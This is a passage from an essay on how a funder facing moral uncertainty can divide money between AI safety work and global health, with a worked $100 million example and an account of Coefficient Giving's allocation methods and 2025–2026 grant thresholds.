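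Democratic consent is also an incomplete guide to poverty relief, because aid recipients, such as Malawian farmers, don't vote in American elections. Shulman and Thornley agree that foreigners' lives matter morally, but voters might still prefer to pay for AI safety by cutting aid.

### Four ways to divide a private budget

A private funder doesn't need voters' consent, but it still has to act without knowing which moral view is right. It can do this in at least four ways.

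The funder can **maximise expected value across moral theories** by giving each theory a probability, putting all their values on one scale and choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average. The theory that assigns the largest values tends to determine the choice. At a combined discount rate of 0.1%, the break-even table implies that a life saved by safety work counts about 17 times as much as one saved by a health programme. If the funder gives that view a 10% probability, and a 90% probability to a contractualist view that gives safety work no weight, a life saved by safety work still counts 1.7 times as much. The method also needs an exchange rate between theories, and contractualists, who compare claims in pairs, don't provide one.

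**Splitting the budget by credence** assigns each theory a share of the money equal to the funder's confidence in it. This needs no exchange rate between theories, but one theory's share may fund weak projects while another's runs out before it has funded all the excellent ones.

The funder can set **a floor for poverty relief**, reserving a minimum for the poor every year and spending the rest wherever it seems to do the most good. This is the most direct answer to Hupfer, because repeated choices can't gradually reduce the minimum. The argument doesn't determine how large the minimum should be, though, and the poor gain less if other donors respond by giving less.

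A funder using a common bar ranks every project on one scale and spends in each area until the next dollar would do equal good in any of them.

An example shows how two of these methods divide $100 million between safety work and health programmes. Suppose that safety work at first saves an expected 400 lives per $1 million, counting only people now alive, and that this rate falls by four with each million spent. Health programmes start at 250 lives per $1 million, and their rate falls by one with each million. Spending the whole budget on either would save 20,000 lives.

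Suppose the funder is 60% confident in contractualism and 40% confident in a view that gives great weight to later generations. If it divides the budget in proportion to that confidence, $60 million goes to health and $40 million to safety, which together save about 26,000 present lives in expectation.

With a common bar, the result depends on how the funder counts lives:

| What the funder counts | Safety | Health |
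|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with a priority weight of 10 for the children health programmes save | $0 | $100 million |
| People now alive, all equally | $50 million | $50 million |
| Later generations too, at a combined rate of 0.1%, with the same priority weight | $68 million | $32 million |
| Later generations too, at 0.1%, without priority | $96 million | $4 million |

The even split saves 26,250 present lives, only slightly more than the split by credence. When returns fall this fast, most mixed budgets save more present lives than spending everything on one side. But $100 million is a small part of either field, so returns might barely fall. In that case, applying a common bar would put nearly all the money on one side, and which side would depend on the funder's choice of scale.

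### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving combines some of these methods. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four broad outlooks that guide its grants. These outlooks focus on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. Coefficient Giving divides money among them mainly according to how credible it finds each one, because it doubts that they can be compared on a common scale. It accepts that this approach won't do the most good by any single standard.

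Coefficient Giving also gives practical reasons for funding several areas. The best projects in each area run out, lessons from one field help in others, and a funder active in several fields can change direction quickly. It acknowledges the case for concentrating on one area too. An investor who knew which share would do best would buy only that one, and a philanthropist, who can't go bankrupt the way an investor can, should be more willing to take risks. Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors, and donors with firmer convictions, can reasonably concentrate on one area.

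Coefficient Giving uses a common bar within global health and wellbeing. It halved that bar in 2026 (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Grants now have to do as much good per dollar as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or save a year of healthy life for every $100. If η is 1, that is 20 times as much good as giving a dollar to a farmer who lives on $1,000 a year. The new bar is roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell has lowered its own bar from 8 to 6 times the benchmark. Since GiveWell's bar is still higher, moving money to its recommendations should do more good and bring the two bars closer together.

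Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI safety commitments, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It also approved over $400 million in 2025 to help people and farm animals, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

AI safety and GiveWell's recommendations should each get $1 billion or more this year, but these amounts don't reflect a fixed ratio. Coefficient Giving called the increase for GiveWell a one-off surge, made mainly because it expects its largest funder and others to give much more later. It wants health programmes to be large enough by then to use the money. Progress in AI is another reason to hurry, since a safe AI transition may make the world rich enough to need less aid. The expected funding depends on volatile assets and may never arrive.

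Coefficient Giving's leaders don't apply one rule throughout. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes trying to equalise returns "within and sometimes across" areas, and says that some choices between outlooks still mean giving less to one so that another can have more. Equalising returns between bednets and AI safety would require a common scale, which the organisation doubts exists. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, sees GiveWell's relatively safe grants as providing modest extra diversification, while Reid thinks the comparison of bars already covers that benefit.

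Some of Coefficient Giving's spending on safety may also eventually pay for bednets. In October, it said that it would give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies.
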